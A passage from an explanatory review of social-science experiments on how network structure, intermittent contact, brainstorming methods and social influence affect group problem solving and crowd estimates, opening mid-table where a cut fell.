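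| Average path length | 2.20 to 3.87 | 1 against 1.67 (2.89 in the ring of 20) |
| How far one step of exploring can go | Anywhere on the map | One variable in or out |
| After a worse result | The player earns less that round and chooses freely in the next | The software restores the previous model |
| Copying | Exact or approximate | The whole model, and only from someone ahead |
| Goal | Points over all rounds | A good final model |

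A local optimum was much harder to leave under Brackbill and Centola's rules than in Wildcat Wells. The software undid every change that made a player's model worse, so the only way out was to copy someone with a better model. If the whole group had gathered at the same local optimum, nobody had a better model to copy, and the group was stuck there permanently. A player in Wildcat Wells could leave a peak at any time by choosing a distant point, losing a few points in that round.

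Brackbill and Centola chose these rules to represent workplaces where people are under constant pressure to improve, or where best practices and the threat of lawsuits discourage experiments. They also ran simulations in which agents sometimes moved at random to worse solutions, and the network had much the same effects. This suggests that their result doesn't depend on strictly banning such moves, although the evidence comes only from simulated agents.

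Copying was also more drastic in the data science competitions, because anyone who copied gave up their entire model and tested nothing new that round. To keep the amount of information on the screen equal, Brackbill and Centola showed members of the fully connected groups only the top four models among all their contacts, while members of the rings saw their four neighbours' models, good or bad. Members of a fully connected group therefore all saw nearly the same few leading models, and someone with a poor model could not copy a middling one. This leader board pushed people towards copying the best, the rule under which dense networks did badly in Wu's simulations.

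The experiments also covered different ranges of speed. In seven of Brackbill and Centola's trials, the slow network had an average path length of 1.67, which made it faster than the fastest network Mason and Watts tested, at 2.20. Perhaps groups do best when information travels at a moderate speed. If so, a fully connected group would be too fast, Mason and Watts's networks with the longest paths would be too slow, and the two results would not conflict. The experiments can't settle this, because they used different problems and mostly different group sizes. Brackbill and Centola also tested only the two extremes among networks where everyone has at least four neighbours, reasoning that the theory predicts a steady change in between.

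Brackbill and Centola also varied the density of their networks. In their groups of 10, each person had nine contacts in one network and four in the other. Their experiment therefore shows the combined effect of fewer links and longer paths, while Mason and Watts's experiment better isolates the effect of how links are arranged.

Differences in scoring probably matter less than they seem to. Mason and Watts added up points from all 15 rounds, which rewards an early lead, while Brackbill and Centola paid for the final model. But in the trial that Brackbill and Centola describe in detail, most people in the ring were ahead from round 5 on, so adding up scores over all the rounds would probably have favoured the ring there too.

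Centola (2022), in *The network science of collective intelligence*, attributes the difficulty to Mason and Watts's experiment, arguing that its players, recruited on a marketplace for small online jobs, are not comparable to professionals who compete under time pressure. For the theory to apply, Centola argues, members must repeatedly choose between exploring and copying, copy only their direct contacts, see how well those contacts' solutions perform, and not know which solutions are popular or successful in the wider group. According to Centola, Wildcat Wells broke the last condition by letting players see what was popular across the group, which led them to conform instead of following the best performer.

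Centola co-wrote the competing experiment, so this is one side's view, and parts of it are doubtful. As He and colleagues describe the game, players saw only their three neighbours' choices and payoffs. They could still notice when two or three neighbours chose the same spot, which may have encouraged some conformity. That would fit the explanation suggested by Barkoczi and Galesic, whose conformist agents also tended to do better in fast networks. But if people naturally pay attention to popularity, that is a limit on how widely the theory applies, not a flaw in the experiment. People in real organizations can often see which ideas are popular, and they rarely have a leader board that ranks those ideas correctly.

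### Problems that hide their best solution

An earlier set of experiments varied the problem as well as the network. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to guess numbers between 0 and 100. Each guess earned a score from a hidden function, plus some random noise. Participants saw their neighbours' guesses and scores and tried to earn as many points as possible over 15 rounds.

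The experimenters compared a fully connected network with three others. In the "lattice", people were linked only to those near them. In the random network, links could join any two people. The "small world" had mostly local links and a few long-range shortcuts. There were also three kinds of problem:

- a function with a single peak, which anyone can find by following improvements in the score
- a function with three peaks, where a search can end on one that isn't the highest
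- a "needle" function, with a broad peak worth 50 points and a narrow one, easily missed, worth 70.

Mason and colleagues found that networks with more long-range connections did better on problems that needed little exploration, while networks with local cliques did better on problems that needed a lot. They also found that group members tended to settle on similar solutions even when an equally good alternative existed. Agreement within a group is therefore poor evidence that its solution is better than the alternatives.

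Sloman, Goldstone and Gonzalez (2019), in *Complex exploration dynamics from simple heuristics in a collective learning environment*, later analyzed behavior in 205 trials from these experiments, with groups of 5 to 19 people. They measured exploration by how widely a set of guesses covered the range, rather than by how often guesses changed, because a person who alternates between 0 and 100 makes large jumps but tests only two numbers. On the needle problem, where people did better in the lattice, members of lattices explored more than the average across all conditions, and members of fully connected groups explored less.

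They suggest that people followed a simple rule of moving further after a low score and staying close after a high one. The rule works well if people can tell what counts as a high score. On the needle problem, few participants found the narrow peak, so most had little reason to suspect that they could score above 50. They settled down much as they did on the single-peak problem. In a fully connected group, everyone also learned of the broad peak at once, so fewer people were left searching elsewhere, where they might have found the narrow one.

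The order of events partly supports this explanation. On the needle problem and in the lattices, a group's exploration in one round predicted its later payoffs better than its payoffs predicted later exploration. Sloman and colleagues caution that the same pattern could appear if higher payoffs made groups converge faster. But they think exploration more likely led to the higher payoffs, because the pattern was especially strong on the needle problem, where the best solution is almost impossible to find without exploring.

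These experiments help narrow down why Mason and Watts and Brackbill and Centola disagree. Participants could guess any number at any time, imitate a neighbour only roughly, and return to a poor guess. They were also trying to earn points in every round. In all these respects the task resembled Wildcat Wells, yet a slow network still did better when the best solution was well hidden. Forced improvement and copying whole solutions may strengthen the case for slow networks, but slow networks can have an advantage without them. Mason and Watts's maps may have hidden their highest peak less well than the needle function did, but there is no common scale for comparing the difficulty of a map, a number line and a statistical model.

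### Combining separate discoveries

In all these tasks, people can use someone else's discovery only by copying it. But many inventions combine earlier ones, which gives a group another reason to keep pursuing several lines of work.

Suppose a group can improve either an engine or a wing, and working on the engine brings better results at first. If everyone can see everyone else's results, they will all work on the engine, and the group will never develop the good wing it needs to build an aeroplane. If the group is split into smaller teams with little contact, one of them may work on the wing for long enough to produce a good one. The teams then need some contact to combine the wing with the engine.

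Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this idea in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They compared fully and partially connected groups of the same size on a computer task in which people could build on earlier innovations. In the fully connected groups, people tended to learn from whoever was most successful, which sharply reduced the variety of solutions. The partially connected groups kept more variety and drew on it to develop complex solutions that no fully connected group produced.

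This seems to contradict the model by Akçakır and colleagues, in which agents that combined their skills did better with more links, but the two studies differ in where variety comes from. In the model, each agent has a permanent skill, so talking to others can never make the agents more alike. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, people's knowledge depended on what they had worked on and copied, so constant contact could remove the differences that made contact valuable. The model is closer to a team of a chemist, an engineer and a lawyer, and the experiment is closer to a team of three chemists who choose their own projects.

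### Searching for facts and for theories

People who are given a score know immediately how good their solution is. Investigators, doctors and market analysts often have no score, and must first collect facts and then work out what those facts mean. Shore and colleagues studied both activities in an experiment on a fictional terrorist attack. Clustering helped people find facts but reduced the number of theories.

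Shore and colleagues trace both effects to the same cause. People in a tight cluster know which facts their colleagues have and which explanations they favour, so they can more easily adopt the cluster's majority view. Coordinating generally helps people search for facts, but they explore more explanations when they work independently.

Market analysts need to both gather data and interpret it. Sharing data on unemployment, growth and credit can save them from collecting the same figures twice. But the more they share, the more they may influence one another's view of what the figures mean. Shore and colleagues point to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when analysts widely agreed that the amount of debt in the American mortgage market was sustainable.

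The benefit of clustering for fact-finding also depends on how people communicate. In experiments around 1950, groups of five solved information problems better when everyone communicated through one central person than when all members were linked to each other. The central person received all the information and could pass it on. Shore and colleagues note that participants could use only one link at a time, so extra links didn't give everyone the same information and made it harder to decide whom to contact. In a meeting or on a shared message board, by contrast, one person can inform everyone at once.

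Clustering could also reconcile the conflicting search experiments. Shore and colleagues observe that clustering went with less exploration in both Lazer and Friedman's simulation and Mason and Watts's experiment, even though efficiency had opposite effects in the two. People may be more willing to adopt a solution when several of their contacts already use it, which happens more easily when those contacts are linked to each other. This explanation also fits Brackbill and Centola's experiment, where all of a person's contacts were linked to each other in the fully connected groups, compared with half of the possible pairs in the rings. The less clustered networks did better in both experiments, although they were the faster networks in Mason and Watts's and the slower ones in Brackbill and Centola's.

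The evidence for this reading is still limited. Mason and Watts's eight networks rank in a similar order by clustering and by path length, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. Mason, Jones and Goldstone's results also fit it less well, since their networks with local cliques had the advantage on problems that needed broad exploration. A clearer test would vary clustering while holding density and path length fixed.

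When work involves both facts and theories, changing the network may just move the difficulty from one stage to the other. Shore and colleagues conclude that a structure that helps a group now may hurt it later. Analysts might avoid this by sharing their data freely but writing down their own forecasts before seeing anyone else's.

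## Experiments on working apart between exchanges

Most of the experiments described so far changed who could see whose work, but a group can also keep the same links and change how often it uses them. In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, less frequent contact slowed progress at first but led to better solutions later. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) tested the frequency of contact in groups of people and found a schedule that largely avoided this trade-off.

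### Routes through 25 cities

Participants looked at a map of 25 cities and tried to find the shortest route that visited every city and returned to the start. This travelling-salesperson problem is rugged because changing only one leg of a route would leave a city unconnected, so at least two legs have to change together.

The experiment had 309 participants, according to Boston University's *Taking a Breather from Teamwork Produces the Best Results at Work*. They worked on each map in anonymous groups of three for 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds each. In every round, each person submitted a complete route and learned its length. Participants in the constant condition saw the other two members' latest routes and lengths in every round after the first. Those in the intermittent condition saw this information only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, and those in the isolated condition never saw it.

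Bernstein and colleagues analysed 514 attempts by groups of three, an average of about 86 for each of six conditions. Three were the conditions above, and in the other three people could also save their best route. The table shows results for the three conditions without saving.

| | Constant | Intermittent | Isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which members saw each other's routes | 16 | 5 | 0 |
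| Groups that found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Typical excess over the shortest length (intermittent = 100) | 91 | 100 | 142 |

The last row covers every route each member submitted, with percentages converted from the study's statistical estimates. Isolated groups did clearly worse on this measure, but the small gap between constant and intermittent groups could easily be due to chance.

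Intermittent groups found the shortest route more often than constant groups, but the evidence for this difference is only moderate (p < 0.05). There is stronger evidence that both intermittent and isolated groups found shorter best routes than constant groups did (p < 0.001). The advantage of intermittent groups was that they did about as well as isolated groups at finding the best route and about as well as constant groups at raising the average, though not reliably better in either case.

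### Why contact helped most after a separation

For the first three rounds, members of an intermittent group worked alone and developed different routes. In round 4 they saw each other's work, and their routes became more alike. In rounds 5 and 6 they worked alone again, each trying changes from a new starting point, and their routes became less alike. They saw each other's work again in round 7, and the cycle repeated. In the other two conditions, routes mostly grew more alike over time.

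Solutions improved more in the rounds when intermittent groups had contact than at any other time in the experiment. People with poor routes gained, as expected, because they could copy a better one. The person with the group's best route also improved more in these rounds than in others, even though they had no better route to copy.

Leaders could improve their routes by borrowing part of a worse one. Suppose a leader's route is right in the west and wrong in the east, while a colleague's is longer overall but right in the east. The leader can keep the western half and copy the colleague's eastern half. Under constant contact, the colleague has probably already copied the leader's whole route, including its mistakes. In an isolated group, the colleague still has the better eastern half, but the leader never sees it.

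Bernstein and colleagues checked this explanation by counting the correct legs that appeared in other members' routes but not in the leader's. Leaders in intermittent groups saw more of these legs than leaders in constant groups, and after contact their routes became more similar to their neighbours'. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Problem-solving techniques take on new twist* (2018), strong performers in constant contact generally ignored the weaker ones, who tended to copy them. The counts support the idea that leaders borrowed from other members, but the experimenters did not control which routes people saw, so the leaders may have improved for other reasons.

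A person had a near miss when they had 22 or 23 correct legs and their group had not yet found the shortest route. People in constant contact had near misses in 18.5% of rounds, compared with 10.6% for people in intermittent contact. But they improved on a near miss only 2.9% of the time, compared with 8.9% with intermittent contact. Part of this gap may arise because someone stuck near the solution is counted again in every round. Still, the pattern fits a group that quickly settles on a good route and then stops trying alternatives.

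### Saved routes and lost variety

In the basic version of the task, participants saw their own previous route but had to click through all the cities again to submit a new one. In the other three conditions, the screen also showed each person's best route so far, which they could reload with one click and then edit or resubmit.

This feature had much the same effect as constant contact. The average route improved in all three conditions, but groups tried 20% to 30% fewer different routes. The share of groups that found the shortest route rose from 33.3% to 39.1% under constant contact. It fell from 48.3% to 39.3% under intermittent contact and from 44.1% to 38.1% in isolation. These changes left almost no difference between the three conditions.

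Saving mattered most for the intermittent groups because their members needed to return from time alone with something new. If each person spends the solo rounds reloading a favourite route, the leader can learn little from the next exchange. With saving, the leaders' extra gains in contact rounds did shrink greatly. These groups also found the shortest route less often, which could be chance, but their best routes were significantly longer than without saving. A break from colleagues may therefore do little good if people spend it refining what they already have.

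### Brainstorming and the cost of waiting

Time alone also helps groups that need many new ideas, although largely for a different reason. Alex Osborn, who popularized brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Psychologists tested this by comparing talking groups with "nominal groups", whose members work alone before researchers pool their ideas and remove duplicates. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the four that found no difference all used groups of two.

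Diehl and Stroebe then ran their own experiments to find out why. In one, groups of four had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. Talking groups averaged 28 different ideas and nominal groups 74.5. Average quality was similar, so nominal groups also had more good ideas (9.5 compared with 2.5).

One possible explanation was that people in groups try less hard because nobody can tell who contributed what. Participants did produce more ideas when they expected the researchers to assess them individually, but talking groups still produced far fewer than nominal groups. Fear of criticism was another possible explanation. In a further experiment, participants who expected judges and fellow students to evaluate them produced fewer ideas in some conditions, but this accounted for little of the gap between talking and nominal groups.

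Diehl and Stroebe tested the remaining possible explanation, the need to take turns, by putting students in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member was speaking. Some students had to wait until nobody else was talking, while others could ignore the lights.

| Condition | Average number of ideas per group of four |
|---|---|
| Talking in the same room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, hearing the others | 38 |
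| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, not hearing the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to speak at any time, not hearing the others | 103 |
| Working alone without lights | 106 |

Having to wait roughly halved the number of ideas, though there were only three groups in each condition. No other difference in the table was statistically significant. Whether students could hear each other made little difference. Students in the ordinary groups weren't short of speaking time, since conversation filled only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait, which keeps them from developing new ones. *Production blocking and idea generation*, by Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, likewise proposes that delays disrupt the thinking that produces ideas.

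In the route experiment, nobody had to wait for a turn, but constant contact did harm by drawing people towards the same routes. Waiting and settling on similar ideas therefore need different remedies. Group members can avoid waiting by writing their ideas down at the same time. Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy (2018), in *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, report that a short workshop session produced twice as many ideas when people shared them on slips of paper instead of aloud. But if people can read each other's slips from the start, they may still settle on similar ideas too early.

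### The nominal group technique

Working alone before meeting avoids both problems. In the nominal group technique, members usually write down ideas in silence, read them out in turn, discuss them and then rank or vote on them individually. The technique is older than Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, but their results help explain why it works. Diehl and Stroebe recommend a similar division of labour, in which individuals produce ideas and the group evaluates them.

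In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2009) compared ordinary teamwork in groups of four with a process in which members first worked alone. Groups that used this process produced about three times as many ideas per unit of time, and both the average quality of their ideas and the quality of their best ideas were higher.

A large pool of ideas is useful only if the group can recognize the good ones. Groups that began with individual work were better at this, but Girotra and colleagues found that both kinds of group judged their ideas poorly. The route task avoided this difficulty because the computer showed the length of every route.

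The same difference may explain why the studies disagree about whether building on other people's work helps. Leaders in the route experiment seem to have gained from borrowing, but Girotra and colleagues found that ideas that built on earlier ones were worse on average. A participant who borrows part of a route learns at once whether it helped, while someone who extends a colleague's product idea has to guess whether the change improved it.

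Groups may still be good at developing ideas once they have some. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Nicholas Kohn and colleagues in which groups combined ideas better than individuals did. In *Beyond Idea Generation* (2016), participants developed an idea the researchers had chosen. Raters scored the work of interacting groups higher overall than that of individuals or nominal groups.

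The nominal group technique usually moves from solo work to discussion only once, whereas Bernstein and colleagues' intermittent groups went back to working alone after each exchange. In three brainstorming experiments by Runa Korde and Paul Paulus, alternating between individual and group sessions produced more ideas than using only one kind of session, according to a summary quoted in Utley's *Alternate Solo & Team*.

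### From short puzzles to real teams

Bernstein and colleagues tested groups of three, so each person saw at most two other routes at a time. In a larger group, each person would see many more alternatives at once, but many more people could also copy the same leading route. The experiment tested only one schedule, and each attempt lasted about 14 minutes at most, so the results can't show whether a team should meet daily or weekly.

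The payment scheme may also have encouraged exploration. Apart from a fixed fee and a bonus for practice problems, participants earned 50 cents for each round in which they found the shortest route and nothing for coming close. Until they found it, trying a worse route didn't reduce their pay. In Mason and Watts's game, by contrast, a player who left a good point to explore lost points immediately.

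The benefit should also depend on the problem. Bernstein and colleagues don't expect it on very simple or extremely rugged problems, where slow networks also lost their advantage in Herrmann and colleagues' simulations. Groups might also gain from constant contact if they share skills before they copy solutions, as agents did under the "collaborate first, copy later" rule in Akçakır and colleagues' simulation.

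The participants also didn't divide the work. Everyone drew a whole route, and nobody depended on anyone else's. In a software team, two people may build parts that have to fit together, and the parts could fail to fit if the two work apart for too long. Jesse Shore, one of the researchers, told Boston University that experimenting is clearly wrong when the task is to get people to the right places for an event.

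Bernstein and colleagues compare their intermittent groups to Agile, a way of running projects in short bursts of work. In *Iterative Coordination and Innovation*, Ghosh and Wu (2020) tested one common Agile practice, frequent short meetings about progress and goals, in a one-day software competition run with Google. Mentors visited all 38 teams every two hours. They just greeted some teams, but asked others what they had done, what they would do next and whether their goals had changed.

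Judges rated the products of the teams with check-ins about 0.6 points higher for value on a five-point scale, but about half a point lower for novelty. The evidence for the loss of novelty was weaker. Teams with check-ins also combined their code more often and made less use of advanced tools that required specialist knowledge. Members of every team could talk to each other all day, so the study shows the effect of adding structured meetings to a team already in contact. It does not replicate the route experiment or provide evidence about periods of isolation.

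Ghosh and Wu then varied the number of meetings in a laboratory study of 70 teams of three, which had an hour to design a product for a student room or apartment. Teams with two check-ins produced more valuable but less novel designs than teams with one check-in that also covered goals. Members of the teams with two check-ins also drew fewer sketches of their own before the team began its final design. However, neither schedule required anyone to work alone.

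## Experiments on people estimating numbers

People estimating a number can't tell whose answer is best and copy it, as people could in most of the search experiments. They still change their guesses when they see other people's, and researchers disagree about whether this makes the group's combined answer worse. Much of the debate began with *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), which reported three kinds of harm from even mild social influence.

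### Swiss statistics in groups of 12

Lorenz and colleagues brought 144 students in Zurich into a computer laboratory, 12 at a time. Each group answered six questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered every question five times before learning the correct answer. They were paid for each answer within 40% of the correct figure, and more for closer answers, but not for agreeing with others.

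On two of the questions, the students saw the average of all 12 answers before answering again. On two others, they saw every student's answer and a graph of how each person's answers had changed. On the remaining two, they saw nothing about the other students' answers. The researchers rotated the questions between groups, so each question appeared in all three conditions.

Most guesses were too low, but a few were far too high. Switzerland's true population density was 184 people per square kilometre, and the median guess was 130, but the average first guess was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean as the group's combined answer, which they calculated by averaging the logarithms of the guesses and converting the result back into an ordinary number. This reduces the effect of a few enormous guesses, and it gave 132 for population density.

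When students saw other people's answers, their own answers became much more alike, but the combined answer did not become significantly more accurate. The answers also shifted so that the truth was closer to the edge of their range. The researchers measured this by counting the answers above and below the truth and taking the smaller number, so a group scored 6 if the truth was in the middle and 0 if it was outside the range. Seeing others' answers lowered this score by about 1. Students who saw others' answers gained more confidence than those who didn't.

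### Less diversity without more error

Despite these effects, collective error fell slightly when students saw others' answers, especially when they saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues think this was because of the questions they chose. A few huge guesses pushed the average above the truth while most students were below it, so moving towards the average usually meant moving towards the truth. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) found the same pattern when they reanalysed the data in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. Answers shifted clearly upwards when students saw the average (p < 0.000001), but not when they saw all 12 answers (p = 0.14). On questions that people tend to overestimate, showing the average could have made the combined answer worse.

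The students' individual answers must also have improved on average. By the diversity prediction theorem, average individual error has to fall if diversity falls and collective error doesn't rise. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that Farrell confirmed this improvement in a 2011 reanalysis and that later experiments found the same. Some of the students' extra confidence may therefore have been justified.

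The change in the range of guesses is a problem mainly for someone who relies on the group for advice. In the earlier example, four people guess 70, 90, 110 and 150 when the truth is 100. Suppose they learn that their average is 105, and each moves nine-tenths of the way towards it. Their new guesses are 101.5, 103.5, 105.5 and 109.5. Everyone is closer to the truth, and the average is still 105. But the truth is now below all four guesses, so an official who treats the range as a measure of uncertainty would rule out the right answer.

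Other evidence suggests that contact can increase collective error. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013), 59 people answered 15 general-knowledge questions, saw one other participant's answer and confidence rating, and could then revise their own. Afterwards, the group's mean, median and geometric mean were all more likely to be far from the truth. Participants mostly kept their own answer when they were more confident than their partner, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Even answers with the second-highest confidence rating were bad or very bad 39% of the time. One partner's answer also contains more random error than the average of 12 answers, which might help explain why the results were worse than in Zurich.

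### How repeated averaging leads to agreement

A model that the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced in 1974 helps explain when exchanging guesses changes the combined answer. In each round, everyone replaces their answer with a weighted average of their own answer and those of their neighbours. The weights stay the same from round to round, as Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, explains. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and people keep some weight on their own answers, the group eventually agrees on

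final answer = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the first person's starting guess and w₁ is that person's share of the influence. The shares add up to 1. For the four guesses above, the result depends heavily on who has the most influence:

| Who has influence | Calculation | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | (70 + 90 + 110 + 150) / 4 | 105 |
| Half with the person who said 150 | 150/2 + (70 + 90 + 110)/6 | 120 |
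| Half with the person who said 90 | 90/2 + (70 + 110 + 150)/6 | 100 |

One way to get half the influence is to be at the centre of the network. Suppose the person who said 150 sees the average of the other three, while each of the others sees only this person's number. Everyone moves halfway towards what they see. After one round, the person in the centre is at 120 and the others are at 110, 120 and 130. After another, the person in the centre is still at 120 and the others are at 115, 120 and 125, so the group is converging on 120.

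People can also gain influence by changing their minds less, even if everyone has the same number of links. Suppose all four people see each other's estimates, but the person who said 90 moves only a third as far towards the others as everyone else does. That person then has three times as much influence as anyone else, again half of the total, and the group ends at 100.

The model is a simplification, but it predicts real revisions fairly well. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016) tested a version of it on 861 people who estimated colour proportions or counted objects in pictures. Most people moved less than halfway towards the group's average. The researchers then predicted each person's final answer by assuming that everyone moved by the typical amount for each round. Their error was 31% lower in the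 colour task and 18% lower in the counting task than if they had assumed that nobody would change their answer. More than two-thirds of the remaining error came from people's inconsistency, which no model could have predicted.

### Groups of 40 with and without a hub

Becker, Brackbill and Centola tested the averaging model in an experiment published in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Participants answered each question three times. Most were in networks of 40 and saw their neighbours' average answer before each revision. In the decentralized networks, everyone had the same number of links. In the centralized ones, a randomly chosen person, the hub, had far more links than anyone else. A control group revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

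The table shows how the error of the combined answer changed between the first and third rounds. A hub "pulled towards the truth" if their first guess was on the same side of the group's average as the truth.

| Type of group | Error of the mean | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 10% lower | 12% lower |
| Hub pulled towards the truth | 43% lower | 48% lower |
| Hub pulled away from the truth | 19% higher | 32% higher |
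| No contact | No significant change | No significant change |

Diversity in the decentralized groups, measured by the standard deviation of the answers, fell by 43%. Yet the combined answer improved, and the average member's error fell by 23%, compared with 3% in the control group. In the centralized groups, the average shifted toward the hub's first guess, and it shifted more when that guess was further away (a correlation of 0.92). Across all questions, these groups showed no reliable gain or loss. Their largest improvements appear only when the results are sorted by whether the hub was helpful, which a group can't know in advance.

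The model predicts that the average would have stayed the same if everyone in a decentralized group had been equally willing to change their answer. The average improved because people who were further from the truth tended to change their answers more. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since someone with a wild guess is usually far from their neighbours and can move further towards them. After Becker and colleagues accounted for this distance, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.25 but did not disappear. Groups in which the pattern was stronger also improved more, like the four people above when the one who said 90 held firm.

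How little people change their answers may indicate their accuracy better than the confidence they report. Madirolas and de Polavieja looked for students in the Zurich experiment who barely changed their answers after seeing others'. When students estimated the length of the Swiss-Italian border, the geometric mean of all their first guesses was 302 km, while the true length is 734 km. For the students who resisted influence, three versions of the method gave between 689 and 780 km. Selecting students by their stated confidence did not improve the estimate in this way. But the data cover only six questions, so the method may work less well elsewhere.

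Becker cautions that social influence may work differently on yes/no questions, where confident people seem to be more accurate only when the majority is already right. If the majority is wrong, discussion could spread the error to more people.

Becker and colleagues argue that the Zurich study was too small to detect an improvement like theirs. This is plausible, because the gain was only about 10% even in their much larger groups. But the Zurich researchers also combined people's guesses using the geometric mean, while Becker and colleagues used the ordinary mean and the median, so the same change in guesses could look better in one study than in the other.

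### Density and the size of the crowd

Density mattered a lot in the search simulations, but Becker and colleagues found that it had almost no effect in simulations of repeated averaging. If everyone has the same number of links, adding more makes the group agree sooner but doesn't change its final estimate. Their experiment doesn't separate the effects of density and centralization, because its decentralized networks were about twice as dense as its centralized ones. Centola also identifies centralization as the key network property for a crowd's estimates.

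Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, applied the averaging model to very large crowds whose members start with independent guesses that are right on average. As such a crowd grows, everyone's opinion approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero. They also found that whether a crowd reaches the truth does not depend on how fast it reaches agreement.

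If everyone's starting guess has the same error variance, s², the variance of the final answer is s² × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²). With equal influence, this is s²/n, so a larger crowd is more accurate. But if one person always has half the influence, that person alone contributes s²/4, so the crowd is less accurate than four people with equal influence, however many people join. If the largest share shrinks to zero, so does the variance, because the sum of the squared shares can't be larger than the largest share.

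A small group that everyone listens to can cause the same problem as a single hub, and so can people who start with no opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the averaging model to networks in which only some people have an initial guess. The final answer may then reflect only a fraction of the available guesses, even in networks that would combine everyone's guesses if everyone started with one. For example, if a hundred people have no idea what a house is worth and first hear the same neighbour's guess, that guess may count far more than the others.

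### When the first guesses are lopsided

Golub and Jackson's condition is less useful for questions like those in Zurich, where the average first guess was badly wrong, because a decentralized group may agree on an answer close to that average. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) used a model to show that the effect of social influence depends on how diverse and accurate the first guesses are. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues combined this idea with centralization in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022).

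In their model, one randomly chosen person has extra influence:

group's answer = c × (that person's guess) + (1 − c) × (average of all the guesses)

Here c measures centralization. At 0, everyone has equal influence, and at 1, one person decides everything.

Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 90 and one guesses 1,000. With equal influence, the group's answer is 181. If c is 1/3 and the extra influence goes to someone who guessed 90, which happens nine times out of ten, the answer falls to about 151, much closer to the truth. If it goes to the person who guessed 1,000, the answer rises to 454. Centralization can therefore help most of the time when a few guesses are far too high, because the extra influence usually goes to someone with a more ordinary guess.

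Centralization is more likely to hurt when guesses are less spread out and tend to be too low. The few high guesses then help raise the average towards the truth, and giving one ordinary person more influence weakens this effect.

Almaatouq and colleagues tested the model on data from four earlier experiments, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues, which covered 2,885 people in 99 groups and 54 estimation tasks. For each task, they checked whether the first guesses better fitted a symmetrical bell curve or a lopsided distribution with a long tail of high guesses. For most tasks, the guesses were lopsided. The more lopsided they were, the more likely the group's average was to improve after people interacted (p < 0.001). Decentralized influence gave smaller errors when the guesses better fitted the bell curve, while centralized influence gave smaller errors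 when they better fitted the lopsided distribution.

This explains part of the conflict between earlier studies, but the explanation depends on what counts as centralized. Almaatouq and colleagues treated a group's independent first guesses as completely decentralized and assumed that any interaction makes influence less equal. By this definition, even Becker and colleagues' decentralized groups became somewhat centralized, because some members revised their guesses less than others. The definition is reasonable, but it makes it hard to tell whether a group improved because influence was concentrated or because the more accurate members had more of it.

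Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the best structure also depends on how a group counts its errors. The model measures how often centralization brings the answer closer to the truth, not by how much. In the example with ten people, centralization helps nine times out of ten, but the average error is 81 either way because the rare failure is so large. If large errors are especially harmful, centralization would be worse. Someone collecting the guesses could also avoid the problem, without giving anyone extra influence, by using the median, which would be 90 here.

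The same reasoning may help explain why studies disagree about whether people should talk freely or only exchange numbers. In an open discussion, talkative or persuasive people can gain extra influence even if everyone can hear everyone else. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), Almaatouq and colleagues apply the averaging model to this question and argue that discussion can do better or worse than exchanging numbers, depending on the first guesses.

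### Choosing whom to follow

In these experiments, people could not choose whom they heard from, and chance determined who became a hub. Outside the laboratory, people often choose their sources and drop those that prove unreliable. In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds*, Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2020) tested whether this helps, using two experiments with 1,421 people, most of them in networks of 12.

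In each of 20 rounds, participants looked at a scatter plot and estimated the correlation between its two variables. Everyone's plot had the same true correlation, but some plots were much harder to read, for example because they had few points or misleading outliers. Participants didn't know how clear their own plot was compared with others'. After round 10, the researchers changed who got the clear plots, so the people worth listening to changed as well.

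The first experiment compared fixed networks, in which everyone had three neighbours, with networks in which people could choose after each round to follow up to three people. In both, participants learned how well everyone had done. Where people could choose, the average member's error was 17% lower and the group's error 18% lower. In rounds 6 to 10 and 16 to 20, after people had had time to find good sources, these differences grew to 36% and 40%. Since nobody could follow more than three people, the groups gained by choosing better sources rather than by having more of them.

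The second experiment let everyone in a network choose whom to follow but varied the feedback. People who saw everyone's results had 20% lower individual error than people who saw only their own, and their groups had 16% lower error. Over the whole game, people who saw only their own results did not clearly do better than people who got no feedback, although the feedback did help in the later rounds of each half. With full feedback, people who had done better tended to have more followers (a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.2 without feedback).

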